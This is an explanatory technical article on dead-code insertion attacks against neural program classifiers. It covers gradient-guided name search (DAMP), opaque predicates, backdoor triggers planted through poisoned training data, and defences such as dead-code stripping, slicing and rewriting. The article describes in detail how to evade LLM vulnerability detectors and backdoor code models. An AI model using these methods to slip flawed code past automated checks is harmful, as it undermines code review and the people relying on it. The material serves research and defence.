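# Dead-code insertion attacks on program classifiers, and how models learn to recognise the inserted code

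## Program classifiers and what dead code does to them

A program classifier is a trained model that predicts a label for source code, such as "vulnerable", the name of a method, or the author of a file. A model that flags risky functions can screen what enters a codebase, and one that predicts method names can expose misleading names during code review.

The model classifies a program from its text without running it, so anyone who can edit the text can try to change the label without changing what the program does. One of the simplest ways is to add dead code, which is code that has no effect on the program's behaviour. A developer might do this to get a flawed function past an automated check, and *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) lists dead branches among the innocent-looking edits that could be used for this purpose.

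### What a classifier reads and what it predicts

A neural network computes with numbers, so its designers must decide how to turn code into numbers. The simplest way is to treat a program as a sequence of tokens, as a language model treats a sentence. CodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code and English text, works this way. It splits an identifier that isn't in its vocabulary into pieces that are, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) limited CodeBERT's input to 512 tokens. With such a limit, dead code added near the top of a long function can push the function's last lines out of the input.

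Other models start from the abstract syntax tree, the structure that a parser builds from code, with names and literal values at the leaves. The best-known example is *code2vec* (Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2018), which uses paths between pairs of leaves. Each pair gives a triple, called a path-context, that contains the value at one leaf, the route through the tree, and the value at the other leaf. The statement `x = 7;` yields the triple (x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7), where the arrows mark steps up and down the tree. The model treats a whole method as an unordered bag of these triples.

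Graph models add more structure. The gated graph neural network in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models* (2020) adds edges for semantic relations to a method's syntax tree. For example, an edge might link a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it.

Four prediction tasks recur in the research on dead code. In method naming, the model sees the body of a method and predicts its name. Alon and colleagues trained code2vec on about 14 million Java methods, and it can only choose among names that it met in training. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the words that make up a name, was 58.4 on a scale of 100. (Word order does not matter, so `linesCount` counts as a perfect answer for `countLines`.)

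Clone detection models predict whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The usual dataset is BigCloneBench, which, according to *CodeXGLUE* (2021), has over six million true pairs and 260,000 false ones, covering only ten kinds of functionality. Defect detection models predict whether a single C function contains a vulnerability. Researchers mostly use the Devign dataset, which has about 27,300 functions from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU, and *One Model, Many Skills* (2026) still uses it. Authorship attribution models predict who wrote a file. For this task, Yang, Shi and colleagues used 660 Python files by 70 entrants to the Google Code Jam programming contest.

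The tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned reached 96.97 per cent accuracy on clone detection and 90.35 per cent on authorship attribution, but only 63.76 per cent on defect detection. The defect detector therefore misclassified more than a third of functions before any attack.

### Edits that leave behaviour alone

A semantics-preserving transformation is an edit that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, such as renaming a variable or rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) mentions work that used such edits to enlarge training sets and to protect intellectual property through obfuscation.

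Dead-code insertion belongs to the same family and comes in two main forms. An unused declaration creates a variable that the rest of the program never reads:

`int total;`

A never-executed statement sits behind a condition that is always false:

`if (false) { total = 1; }`

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model give a wrong answer. For code, the attacker starts with a program *P* that the model labels correctly and changes it into a program *P′* that behaves identically but receives a different label.

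The idea came from image recognition, where an attacker can change thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. Every edit to code is visible, so Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, limited themselves to one renamed variable or one added declaration per program. They chose these edits because both are safe to make without analysing what the program means, whereas reordering statements requires proof that the statements do not depend on each other.

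### How a sorting method becomes "escape"

Yefet and colleagues took a short Java method that sorts an array of integers. Two nested loops compare neighbouring elements and swap any pair that is out of order. The method carries the uninformative name `f1`, and code2vec correctly predicts `sort` with a probability of 98.54 per cent. They then added one line at the end:

`int upperhexdigits;`

Nothing reads the variable, so the method sorts as before. The model now predicts `escape`, with a probability that rounds to 100 per cent. Yefet and colleagues had picked `escape` as the target and then searched for a variable name that would produce it.

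code2vec turns each path-context into a vector and gives it an attention weight, a positive number that sets how much the context counts. The weights sum to one. The code vector, ***v***, represents the whole method and is the weighted average of the context vectors. Each known method name *y* also has a vector, ***t****ᵧ*, and the probability of a name grows with the product ***v*** · ***t****ᵧ*.

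The new line adds leaves to the syntax tree, and each new leaf forms paths to leaves that were already there. Call the total attention on these new contexts *β*, and their own weighted average ***u***. Since the weights must still sum to one, the old contexts shrink in proportion, and the new code vector is

***v′*** = (1 − *β*) ***v*** + *β* ***u***

provided that the old contexts all stay in the bag. So an inert line takes influence away from the code that does the work. How much it must take follows from the probabilities. At 98.54 per cent for `sort`, `escape` can have had at most 1.46 per cent, which puts `sort` ahead by at least 4.2 on the model's internal scale (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities). If the new contexts attract half of the attention, they must favour `escape` by more than 4.2 to reverse the order. If they attract only a tenth, they must favour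 it by about 38. One declaration supplies a small minority of all the paths in the method, so a flip this complete needs a name to which the model gives heavy weight, or one that points very strongly to `escape`, or both.

The variable name presumably has such a strong effect because methods that escape special characters, in a web address for example, often hold a table of hexadecimal digits, and code2vec was trained on enough of them to link the name with the label. This link is useful in ordinary code. Alon and colleagues measured how much the model depends on such clues by hiding parts of its input. The F1 score fell from 58.4 to 40.6 when they hid the tree paths but kept the names and other leaf values, and to 12.3 when they hid the leaf values but kept the paths. They had trained the model on popular open-source projects, where programmers tend to choose good names, and they warned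 that misleading names would make its predictions less accurate.

Yefet and colleagues tested the same explanation with a cruder experiment. They chose variable names that occurred disproportionately often under each target label in the training data, without using the model's gradients, and declared them as unused variables. This changed about 71 per cent of predictions to the target for the label `mergeFrom` and about 37 per cent for `run`, but less than 5 per cent for the other eight labels they tried. Co-occurrence thus explains part of the effect, but the model has also learned associations that a frequency count does not find.

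The position of the inserted code matters little in code2vec, which treats a method as an unordered bag, so a line at the end can count as much as one at the top. Yefet and colleagues saw similar results in preliminary trials with the declaration elsewhere.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count success

The `escape` example is a targeted attack, because the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. A non-targeted attack accepts any wrong label and is usually easier. The two are the same for a defect detector with two labels, since only one label can be wrong for a given program.

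Attacks also differ in how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attack uses the model's internals, especially its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) further divide black-box attacks by what those outputs contain in *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data*. Some models return a confidence score with each label, so the attacker can tell whether an edit has helped even when the label does not change. Others return only the label, which gives the attacker much less information. An attacker without access to the internals can still use gradients by training a substitute model, attacking that, and hoping the result also fools the original.

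Papers report results as an attack success rate or as robustness. The attack success rate is the share of attacked programs whose correct prediction becomes wrong, and robustness is the share of correctly classified programs on which the attack fails. Over the same set of programs, the two add up to 100 per cent. For example, when Yefet and colleagues inserted unused variables with randomly drawn names, code2vec's robustness was 54.90 per cent, so the attack succeeded on 45.10 per cent of methods. This random search had as many tries per method as their own, more deliberate attack. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts the name the attacker chose. If the attacker wants `escape` and the model predicts `indexOf`, Yefet and colleagues count the model as robust, although its prediction is wrong.

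Attack success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because they can have different denominators. Yang, Shi and colleagues count only programs that the model classified correctly and that have at least one local variable. Their attack, ALERT, renames variables rather than inserting code, but its results show how much the denominator can affect the success rate. ALERT succeeded on 53.62 per cent of eligible functions against the CodeBERT defect detector. The detector classified only 63.76 per cent of functions correctly before the attack, so ALERT's success rate over the whole test set would be at most 34 per cent.

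All of this assumes the model is already trained. An attacker who can reach the training data can instead poison it by adding altered, mislabelled examples. The model then learns to give the attacker's label whenever a certain inserted pattern, the trigger, appears, and behaves normally on everything else. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a review of 68 papers, distinguishes poisoning from adversarial attacks by timing. Poisoning contaminates the model during training, while an adversarial example exploits an existing weakness.

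Dead code can serve in either role, and the same line of text might appear in both. The declaration of `upperhexdigits` relied on an association that ordinary training had produced and that the attacker had to find. A poisoner instead creates the association and has much more freedom in choosing the line.

### Fixed templates, parameterised templates and learned insertions

Insertions differ in how much of their text changes from one program to the next. A fixed template is the same text everywhere. Yefet and colleagues give an example that happened to work on more than one method:

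`int introsorter = 0;`

A parameterised template keeps a constant shape but has one or more holes, which the attacker fills separately for each program. The sorting example used the template `int ___;` with a variable name in the hole:

`int upperhexdigits;`

In a learned insertion no part of the text need stay constant. The attacker selects or writes the content for each program with the help of a model. For the sorting method, whose parameter is `array`, a language model might propose a line that looks at home there:

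`if (false) { int pivot = array[array.length / 2]; }`

The attacker can choose the inserted content in several ways. The variable name in `int ___;` can be random. The attacker can also use gradients to find a name, holding the model's weights constant and computing which change of name would most raise the probability of the wanted label. With black-box access, the attacker can try names one after another and keep whichever lowers the model's confidence in the right answer, or ask a language model for names that suit the surrounding code. Even a fixed template may come from a long search that the attacker runs once, then reuses the result.

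Attacks can also combine selection methods. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes DIP, an attack that inserts snippets from other programs as dead code. The attacker uses a substitute model to score possible insertion points and needs only the predicted label from the target model.

How an attacker chooses the inserted code mostly determines how much access and computing the attack needs. For a defender, how much that code varies may matter more, because it determines what recurs across programs. A fixed template inserts the same line into every program, and a parameterised template inserts a line of the same form with a new name each time, whether the name comes from a gradient or a random draw. A model that learned to ignore unused declarations could therefore resist both, but a learned insertion might give it no constant pattern to learn.

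## Keeping inserted code inert, and trying to strip it out

An inserted line is useful to an attacker only if the program still compiles and behaves as it did before, so the line can't clash with existing names or have side effects. A defender can take advantage of this requirement, because a tool that can prove that a line does nothing can delete it before the program reaches the classifier.

### What can go wrong with one extra line

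Inserting even a declaration like `int total;` can break a program. A Java method that already has a parameter or local variable called `total` won't compile with a second one. If `total` is instead a field of the surrounding class, the code compiles, but `total` now refers to the new variable, so a later `total = 5;` leaves the field unchanged. The view of Yefet and colleagues that a declaration needs no semantic analysis therefore holds only if the attacker has checked that the name is free. In their sorting example, they put the declaration on the last line, where no later code can use the new name. This doesn't work in a method that ends with `return`, because Java rejects any statement after the `return` as unreachable.

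Code can also change a program without ever running. If a Python function contains `if False: total = 1`, Python treats `total` as local throughout the function, so trying to read a global variable of that name there raises an error. The line `if False: yield` turns the function into a generator, so calling it no longer runs its body. A declaration that sets an initial value is riskier because it does run. For example, `int first = array[0];` crashes on an empty array even if nothing reads `first`.

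In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong checked their insertions in three stages. They first applied rules to the inserted text, which in a dead branch could contain only letters, digits and underscores. They then ran each altered function through Tree-sitter, a parser that keeps going after an error, and accepted it if it had no more errors than the original. Finally, they ran the GCC compiler's syntax check on 1,434 functions that compile on their own. All of these still compiled with a dead branch, a comment or preprocessor text inserted, but renaming a variable broke 131 of them because the new name collided with one from a standard header, such as `size_t` or `printf`. The researchers do not claim to have proved that the altered functions behave identically to the originals.

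### Four constructions compared

An unused variable declaration is the shortest insertion. Java and C both accept it, although a C compiler can be set to warn about it, and the build will then fail if the project treats warnings as errors. Go's specification allows compilers to reject a variable that a function declares and never uses, and the standard compiler does so. Assigning a value doesn't count as a use, so the attacker needs a second line, such as `_ = total`, that reads the variable and discards the value, which gives a defender more text to match.

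An `if (false)` branch can hold more code. Java normally treats unreachable code as an error, so `while (false) { total = 1; }` doesn't compile. The Java Language Specification makes an exception for `if` so that programmers can use constant flags to switch debugging code on and off. Go also accepts `if false`. Both languages' compilers still check the code inside the branch, so names must be declared and types must match.

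An opaque predicate is a condition whose value the attacker knows but an analysis tool cannot easily determine. One example is `random() < 0`, which is always false because `random()` never returns a negative number. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, used such conditions in the dead code they planted in training data. The body of the branch never runs, but the program still evaluates the condition, and each call to `random()` advances the random number generator. A simulation that fixes its random seed to get repeatable results would therefore give different results after the insertion.

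In C and C++, the attacker can also put text between `#ifdef DEBUG_MODE` and `#endif`. The preprocessor discards this text before compilation unless the build defines `DEBUG_MODE`. The text doesn't have to be correct C, so the attacker has more freedom than in a dead branch. But a developer who turns on debugging may turn on the inserted text too. This method isn't available in Java or Go, which have no such preprocessor.

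### What a compiler deletes

The obvious defence is to remove dead code before classification. Compilers already do this to make programs smaller and faster. The C function below squares a number, and the rest of its code has no effect on the result unless the build defines `DEBUG_MODE`.

```
int square(int x) {
    int total = 7;
    int r = x * x;
    if (1 < 0) { r = total; }
    if (random() < 0) { puts("s"); }
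#ifdef DEBUG_MODE
    r = r + 1;
#endif
    return r;
}
```

An optimising compiler works through it roughly as follows:

1. The preprocessor drops `r = r + 1;`.
2. The compiler works out that `1 < 0` is false, a step known as constant folding.
3. No path now leads to `r = total;`, so the compiler deletes that branch.
4. It then looks for values that nothing reads. Only the deleted branch read `total`, so the declaration goes too.

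The compiler keeps the branch under `random() < 0` because it ordinarily has no information about the result of `random()` except its integer type, which allows negative values. It can't delete the call to `puts` either, because the call would print visible text if the branch ran.

The compiler makes most of these deletions in an internal form of the program, which uses jumps instead of loops and may lack the original variable names. Classifiers such as code2vec rely heavily on those names. A defender must therefore make the same deletions in the source code or train a classifier on the internal form.

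### A sine below minus two

Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi considered this defence and argued that compilers would miss many dead branches. Their example was the condition `sin(x) < -2`, which is always false because a sine lies between −1 and 1. They reported that clang, a C compiler, could not establish this even at its highest optimisation level. JBMC, a verifier for Java programs, also failed to prove it.

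The example probably no longer works against GCC, the other major open-source C compiler. *Implement range-op entry for sin/cos* (Jelinek, 2023) added a rule that the result of a sine or cosine lies between −1 and 1. GCC widens this interval slightly to allow for rounding errors in the maths library, and applies no bounds if the maximum size of those errors is unknown. The accompanying test compiles a branch on `sin(x) < -1.0` and checks that GCC removes it at the common optimisation level `-O2` on Linux with the GNU C library. GCC should remove a branch on `sin(x) < -2` for the same reason.

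The evidence on LLVM is less direct. arsenm (2023), in *ValueTracking*, added tracking of properties of a sine's result, such as whether it can be infinite, but not of the fact that it lies between −1 and 1. LLVM's *Range of sin(x) and cos(x)* (2023) is a bug report from later that year about this missing range. Zheng (2025), in *Add basic ConstantFPRange support*, proposed basic range tracking for floating-point numbers in several optimisation passes. In February 2026, a patch to LLVM's *ValueTracking* included a helper that recognises values no larger than 1 in magnitude, but it covers only one operation on AMD graphics processors, not the sine function. Clang may well still keep the branch, but this evidence doesn't prove it. It is also unclear whether a current version of JBMC would still fail.

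In any case, an attacker can replace the sine with something harder:

`if (7*y*y - 1 == x*x) { puts("s"); }`

This condition is never true for whole numbers, because a square leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4 when divided by 8, while the left side leaves 7, 6 or 3. This also holds under integer overflow in Java, where numbers wrap around at a multiple of 8. Range tracking doesn't help, since both sides can be large or small. Some verifiers use SMT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula. These solvers could in principle find the contradiction, but Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi argue that an attacker can easily write false conditions that they can't resolve in practice.

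### Undecidable in general, easy for simple templates

No tool can find all unreachable code. Suppose one could. Take any program *Q*, and write a new program that runs *Q* to its end and then executes one more statement, `mark();`. That statement is reachable exactly when *Q* finishes. The tool could therefore tell, for every program, whether it ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this. (A real computer has finite memory, so the question has a computable answer in principle, but the number of possible states makes an exhaustive check hopeless.)

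Although the proof rules out a tool that is right about every program, a tool can still identify easy cases such as `if (false)` and leave the rest alone, as compilers do. A linter, which checks source code for suspicious patterns without running it, can find unused declarations by listing a function's variables and removing those that the function reads. Even an opaque predicate offers little protection if the attacker keeps reusing it. Once a defender has noticed `random() < 0` in a few programs, a text search will find the others without having to prove that the code is dead.

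The defender can also tolerate mistakes that a compiler can't. Nobody will run the classifier's copy of the program, so a wrong deletion reduces accuracy but breaks nothing. If the defender deleted every branch with an odd-looking condition, though, an attacker who knew the rule could put the vulnerable code itself under `if (random() >= 0)`, which is always true. The defender would then delete the vulnerability before the classifier saw it.

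### What stripping costs

Researchers often train and test vulnerability detectors on single functions cut out of larger projects. These functions lack the headers and type definitions that a compiler needs, so a compiler pass may not even start. A tolerant parser such as Tree-sitter can still find `if (0)`, but declarations are harder to judge without the types. Consider this line of C++:

`std::lock_guard<std::mutex> guard(m);`

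Nothing reads `guard`, but creating it locks `m` until the end of the block. A tool without type information might delete the line, and the classifier would then receive code that appears to have a race condition, in which two threads change the same data at once.

Sometimes dead code is itself evidence of a bug. A C programmer might try to reject negative lengths with this check:

`if (length < 0) return -1;`

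If `length` is an unsigned integer, a check for a negative value is dead code, and an optimising compiler will delete it. To someone looking for vulnerabilities, the useless check is a clue that a negative length may get through as a huge positive one. In Apple's well-known "goto fail" flaw of 2014, a duplicated `goto fail;` line made the rest of a signature check unreachable, so Apple's software accepted connections that it should have refused. A dead-code pass would delete the skipped part of the check, which is much of the evidence of the flaw.

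Programmers also leave plenty of harmless dead code in their programs, such as old debugging branches and variables that a later edit made redundant. Stripping removes this code too, and a classifier trained on unstripped code may classify the stripped programs differently. The defender would probably need to strip the training data in the same way and retrain.

### Tests of stripping and rewriting

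Sun, Oprea and Wong tested a partial version of the defence on language models that detect vulnerabilities. They removed comments and preprocessor directives from each function before classification. Attacks that hid text there then failed completely, but attacks that used dead branches worked as well as before. Those branches had conditions as simple as `if (0)`, which a compiler can resolve immediately. The cleaning step left these branches in place, so the result isn't evidence against removing dead code.

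The cleaning also shifted predictions on code that nobody had attacked. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, flagged 1,685 of 5,000 vulnerable functions after cleaning, up from 1,552. On 500 harmless functions, its false alarms rose from 84 to 90, while OpenAI's GPT-4o's fell from 181 to 149. These shifts are unsurprising because 57 per cent of the functions contained comments.

More direct evidence on dead-code removal comes from JPlag, a program that detects plagiarism in student assignments without using a trained classifier. It turns each program into a sequence of tokens without names and looks for long matching stretches, which a cheating student can break up by inserting dead statements. In *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, Sağlam and Schmid (2025) tested a defence that works out which parts of a program depend on which, deletes those with no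 effect and puts the rest into a standard order. Against inserted dead code, the defences they tested widened the gap between the median similarity of copied pairs and that of unrelated pairs by up to 99.65 percentage points.

The defence converts its dependency graph back into a sequence before comparing programs. Comparing the graphs directly might also resist dead code, but *Same Same But Different* (2025) calls this infeasible in practice because it requires finding one graph inside another, a problem with no known fast solution.

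Program slicing could remove some of the inserted code that a compiler leaves. A slice keeps only the statements that can affect a chosen value. In the `square` function, a slice for the returned value drops the whole `random()` branch, because printing "s" can't change `r`. The slicer doesn't have to prove that the condition is false. The attacker can respond by adding `r = 0;` inside the branch, which forces the slicer to keep it. The defender must also decide which value to slice for, which is difficult without knowing where the vulnerability is.

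Conventional slicers rely on program analysis, but language models can now slice programs fairly well. *Static Program Slicing Using Language Models With Dataflow-Aware Pretraining and Constrained Decoding* (2026) reports a model whose slices exactly matched the reference for 92.20 per cent of Java programs and 83.15 per cent of Python programs. About one Python slice in six therefore contained an error, which would be passed on to any classifier that read the slices. It remains an open question how far slicing would reduce the success of dead-code attacks.

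A language model can also rewrite the entire program in a standard style. In *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, Ye, Li and colleagues gave ten language models 100 poisoned examples of each kind of trigger to rewrite. Rewriting disrupted the dead-code trigger in 93 to 100 per cent of examples, depending on the model. The test didn't measure how accurately a classifier labels the rewritten code, and the researchers consider the method too expensive for routine use on collections of millions of programs.

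Rewriting was much less effective against triggers made of live code in an unusual style, such as a `while` loop where most programmers would write `for`. The same ten models disrupted only 48 to 77 per cent of these. Ye and colleagues also tested a rule that enforced a single coding style, using a CodeBERT model with 5 per cent of its training data poisoned. The attack's success rate fell from 89.1 to 7.2 per cent when the rule replaced the trigger with equivalent code in another style, but rose to 99.2 per cent when the enforced style was the trigger itself.

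## Fixed statements and templates with a searched name

The cheapest insertion for an attacker is a line that works in every program. Yefet and colleagues found one that worked in several. code2vec had labelled one Java method `reverseArray`, with a probability of 77.34 per cent, and another `indexOf`, with 86.99 per cent. The researchers added the same line to both:

`int introsorter = 0;`

The model then predicted `sort` for each, with a probability that rounds to 100 per cent. In the instructions published with their code, Yefet and colleagues suggest typing the line into each of the paper's examples to get the same result. Introsort is a well-known sorting algorithm, so the name presumably appeared mostly in sorting methods in code2vec's training data.

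Yefet and colleagues report that an insertion that fools the model on one program generally doesn't work on another, apart from a few cases, though they give no figure for how often it does. They also found no significant evidence that an attack built for one model worked on another trained on the same data.

The design of code2vec helps to explain why. An inserted name reaches the model as part of many path-contexts. In Alon and colleagues' design, a layer combines the three parts of each path-context before the model assigns attention, so the same path can get a lot of attention with some values and little with others. The same must be true of names. `introsorter` might get most of the attention when its paths lead to `i` and `elem`, and hardly any when they lead to `socket` and `timeout`. A fixed line also has to shift the model's scores further in some programs than in others, because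 the model is more confident of some labels.

### A name that can change by degrees

An attacker who can't find one name that works on every program can keep the template and search for a new name for each one. Yefet and colleagues presented a method for this, Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs (DAMP), at the OOPSLA programming-languages conference in November 2020.

DAMP adapts the gradient computation used in training. During training, a loss measures the model's error; for code2vec, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. In DAMP, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input, here the name of the new variable.

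A name has no obvious gradient. code2vec stores a vector for each name in a large table, and a name enters the model as a row number. Row numbers are whole numbers, and adjacent rows may hold unrelated names, so the gradient with respect to the row number is zero almost everywhere.

Yefet and colleagues solve this problem by representing the name as a one-hot vector, ***n***, with one entry for every name in the vocabulary. The entry for the chosen name is 1 and all the others are 0. Multiplying this vector by the table selects the same row as before, but the entries can now vary continuously. No program could contain a blend of 0.9 `total` and 0.1 `pivot`, but the model can still compute a loss for it, so the loss has a gradient with respect to ***n***.

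In a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss *J* as if the target label were correct, and takes a step that lowers it:

***n′*** = ***n*** − *η* ∇*J*(target label)

In a non-targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the true label and takes a step that raises it:

***n′*** = ***n*** + *η* ∇*J*(true label)

Here ∇*J* is the gradient with respect to ***n***, and *η* is a positive number that sets the step size. The result is no longer a one-hot vector, so the attacker picks the name with the largest entry, puts it into the program and runs the model to see whether the label has changed.

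### One step with four names

Suppose a model has only four names in its vocabulary and labels a method `sort`. The attacker adds `int total;` and wants the model to label the method `escape` instead. The gradients below are invented, and the step size is 1.

| Name | ***n*** | Gradient for `escape` | Targeted ***n′*** | Gradient for `sort` | Non-targeted ***n′*** |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `total` | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
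| `index` | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| `pivot` | 0 | 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| `hexdigits` | 0 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The targeted attack picks `hexdigits`, so the inserted line becomes `int hexdigits;`. The non-targeted attack picks `index`, which lowers the model's confidence in `sort` more but may lead to a wrong label other than the target, such as `indexOf`.

The step *η* must be large enough to change the name, which in this example means at least about 0.4. With *η* at 0.1, the targeted entries for `total` and `hexdigits` would be 0.98 and 0.24, so the name would not change. When a model is almost certain of the true label, the gradient for a non-targeted attack is close to zero, so the attacker must use a much larger step or exclude the current name from the choice.

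The gradient also estimates how much replacing one name with another will change the loss. Replacing `total` with `hexdigits` should change the loss for `escape` by −2.4 − 0.2 = −2.6. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) had used this estimate to choose which individual characters to change in news articles. The method is fast because one forward and one backward pass through the model give an estimate for every possible swap, whereas an attacker without gradients must run the model once for each. The attack made a topic classifier choose the wrong topic, with at least 90 per cent confidence, for more than 90 per cent of articles, while changing at most a tenth of the characters in each.

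Each entry of the gradient is the dot product of the vector stored for that name and a second vector, the same for all names, that gives the direction in which the loss rises. A name can therefore score well because its vector points in that direction, or partly because its vector is long. According to *STRATA* (2020), the length of a token's vector is related to the token's frequency in the training data. Rare tokens and the most common ones have short vectors, while other common tokens have long ones. An attacker who knows only these frequencies can pick promising names without gradients. The paper proposes such names as replacements for existing variables, but the same reasoning should apply to choosing the name in an unused declaration.

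The estimate can be badly wrong because the real loss doesn't change linearly. DAMP therefore runs a small breadth-first search from a random name. Against code2vec, Yefet and colleagues tried the two best names from the first gradient. If neither worked, they computed a new gradient at each and tried the two best names from each. The search tries at most six of the 100,000 names that their released code considers, and takes a few seconds. They also checked that the new name didn't clash with a variable already in the method.

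### What the search achieved against code2vec

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on methods from open-source Java projects that code2vec had not seen in training. They kept only methods that the model named correctly and that had at least one local variable or parameter.

In the non-targeted test with an unused declaration, DAMP changed code2vec's prediction for about 78 per cent of methods (21.83 per cent robustness), compared with about 45 per cent for random names (54.90 per cent robustness). DAMP's robustness figure is 22.83 per cent in a later table, but the difference is too small to matter. code2vec is so sensitive to an extra variable that an attacker can do a good deal of damage without access to gradients.

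The third method in the comparison, which the researchers call TF-IDF, picks the name with the largest share of its occurrences under a given label. Robustness against this method was 84.00 per cent, so it was a much weaker attack than using random names. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a name seen only once in training gets a perfect score for the label it appeared under, even if the model has learned almost nothing about it. This can't be the whole explanation, since many randomly drawn names must be rare too.

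The paper's abstract reports success rates of up to 94 per cent for non-targeted attacks and 89 per cent for targeted ones, but both figures come from renaming an existing variable. The best results for dead code were 78 and 77 per cent. Yefet and colleagues suggest that a renamed variable has more influence because it usually occurs in several places. In their sorting example, `array` occurs nine times, while the name in an unused declaration occurs once.

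For the targeted test, they drew ten labels at random from those that occur at least 10,000 times in the training data. The table gives code2vec's robustness in per cent, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack. In the first column of results, the attacker named the unused variable after the target label or used one of the names closest to it in the model's table.

| Target label | Label used as name | TF-IDF | DAMP |
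|---|---|---|---|
| `mergeFrom` | 99.82 | 29.34 | 22.65 |
| `run` | 99.36 | 62.87 | 77.63 |
| `remove` | 99.29 | 99.24 | 80.02 |
| `load` | 99.03 | 97.22 | 86.65 |
| `init` | 96.79 | 96.67 | 87.62 |
| `isEmpty` | 99.98 | 99.72 | 87.63 |
| `add` | 99.93 | 95.29 | 93.75 |
| `size` | 99.97 | 98.98 | 95.96 |
| `clear` | 99.07 | 98.55 | 97.89 |
| `value` | 100.0 | 98.16 | 98.33 |

DAMP's success depended heavily on the target label. It made the model predict `mergeFrom` for 77 per cent of methods, but the median across the ten labels was about 12 per cent. `mergeFrom` is a standard method in the Java code that Google's Protocol Buffers tool generates. Generated code repeats the same variable names across projects, which would give the model an unusually strong link between those names and the label.

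Using the label itself as the variable name almost never worked. Programmers seldom give a variable the name of the method that contains it, so the model had little basis for associating the two.

TF-IDF beat DAMP by a wide margin on `run` and narrowly on `value`. On `run`, at least, the vocabulary contained good names that DAMP did not find in its six tries. The robustness figures are therefore upper limits, and a longer search would probably lower them.

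code2vec is also an easy target. It has about 350 million parameters, but most of them are in its tables of names and paths, and very little computation lies between an inserted name and the prediction. Yefet and colleagues attacked two deeper graph networks as well, with six and ten layers, though only by renaming variables. Non-targeted robustness was 57.99 per cent for one and 83.55 per cent for the other, compared with 6 per cent for code2vec. The tasks were very different, since the graph networks only had to choose between two and five variables for a blank in the code, while code2vec chose from about 200,000 method names. None of these networks had the broad pre-training of current language models, so their results say little about how easily one extra name would mislead a newer classifier.

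### Program sketches

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, extended the search for a name to eight kinds of edit, mainly in order to train models that resist them. They first make an edit with its details left blank. The result is a program sketch, an ordinary program with one or more holes in it. The sketch for dead code adds this line at the beginning or the end of a method, chosen at random:

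`if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }`

The branch never runs, and nothing would read the variable even if it did. Like any inserted line, the branch can't go after a final `return` in Java.

The sketch splits the attack into two searches. The choice between adding a dead branch and renaming a parameter has no gradient, so the attacker tries the edits one by one. The attacker can use a gradient to find the name that fills the hole. Ramakrishnan and colleagues put a special placeholder in the hole, compute the gradient there and take the same uphill step as in a non-targeted DAMP attack. They take only one step and keep only the top name, so their search is weaker than the one Yefet and colleagues ran.

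They tested two models that predict method names word by word. Seq2seq is a two-layer recurrent network that processes a program as a sequence of tokens. Code2seq, a successor to code2vec, uses paths through the syntax tree. Both were small, with a vocabulary of 15,000 input tokens, and each was trained on 150,000 methods. Before any attack, seq2seq had an F1 score of 37.8 on a Java test set, and code2seq had 41.4. The table shows how many points each edit lowered F1, first with a random choice for the hole and then with one chosen by gradient.

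| Edit | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a dead branch | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Add a print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Wrap the body in `try`/`catch` | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |
| Rename a field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename a parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Rename a local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
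| Replace `true` or `false` with a comparison | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll a `while` loop once (no hole) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With a gradient-chosen name, the dead branch cost seq2seq about a fifth of its score and code2seq about 7 per cent. code2seq wasn't more robust in general, since it lost more than seq2seq to the print statement. (A print statement changes what the program outputs, so it isn't dead code in the usual sense, although the paper counts it as preserving behaviour.)

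In both models, the dead branch did about half as much damage with a random name as with a searched one. Randomly renaming a local variable lowered seq2seq's score by only 0.3 points and didn't lower code2seq's at all. This suggests that much of the harm came from the added statement itself, whatever name it contained. Ramakrishnan and colleagues also point to the new tokens that insertions bring into a program. They didn't test the template with the same harmless name in every program, which would have separated the effect of the statement from that of the name more cleanly.

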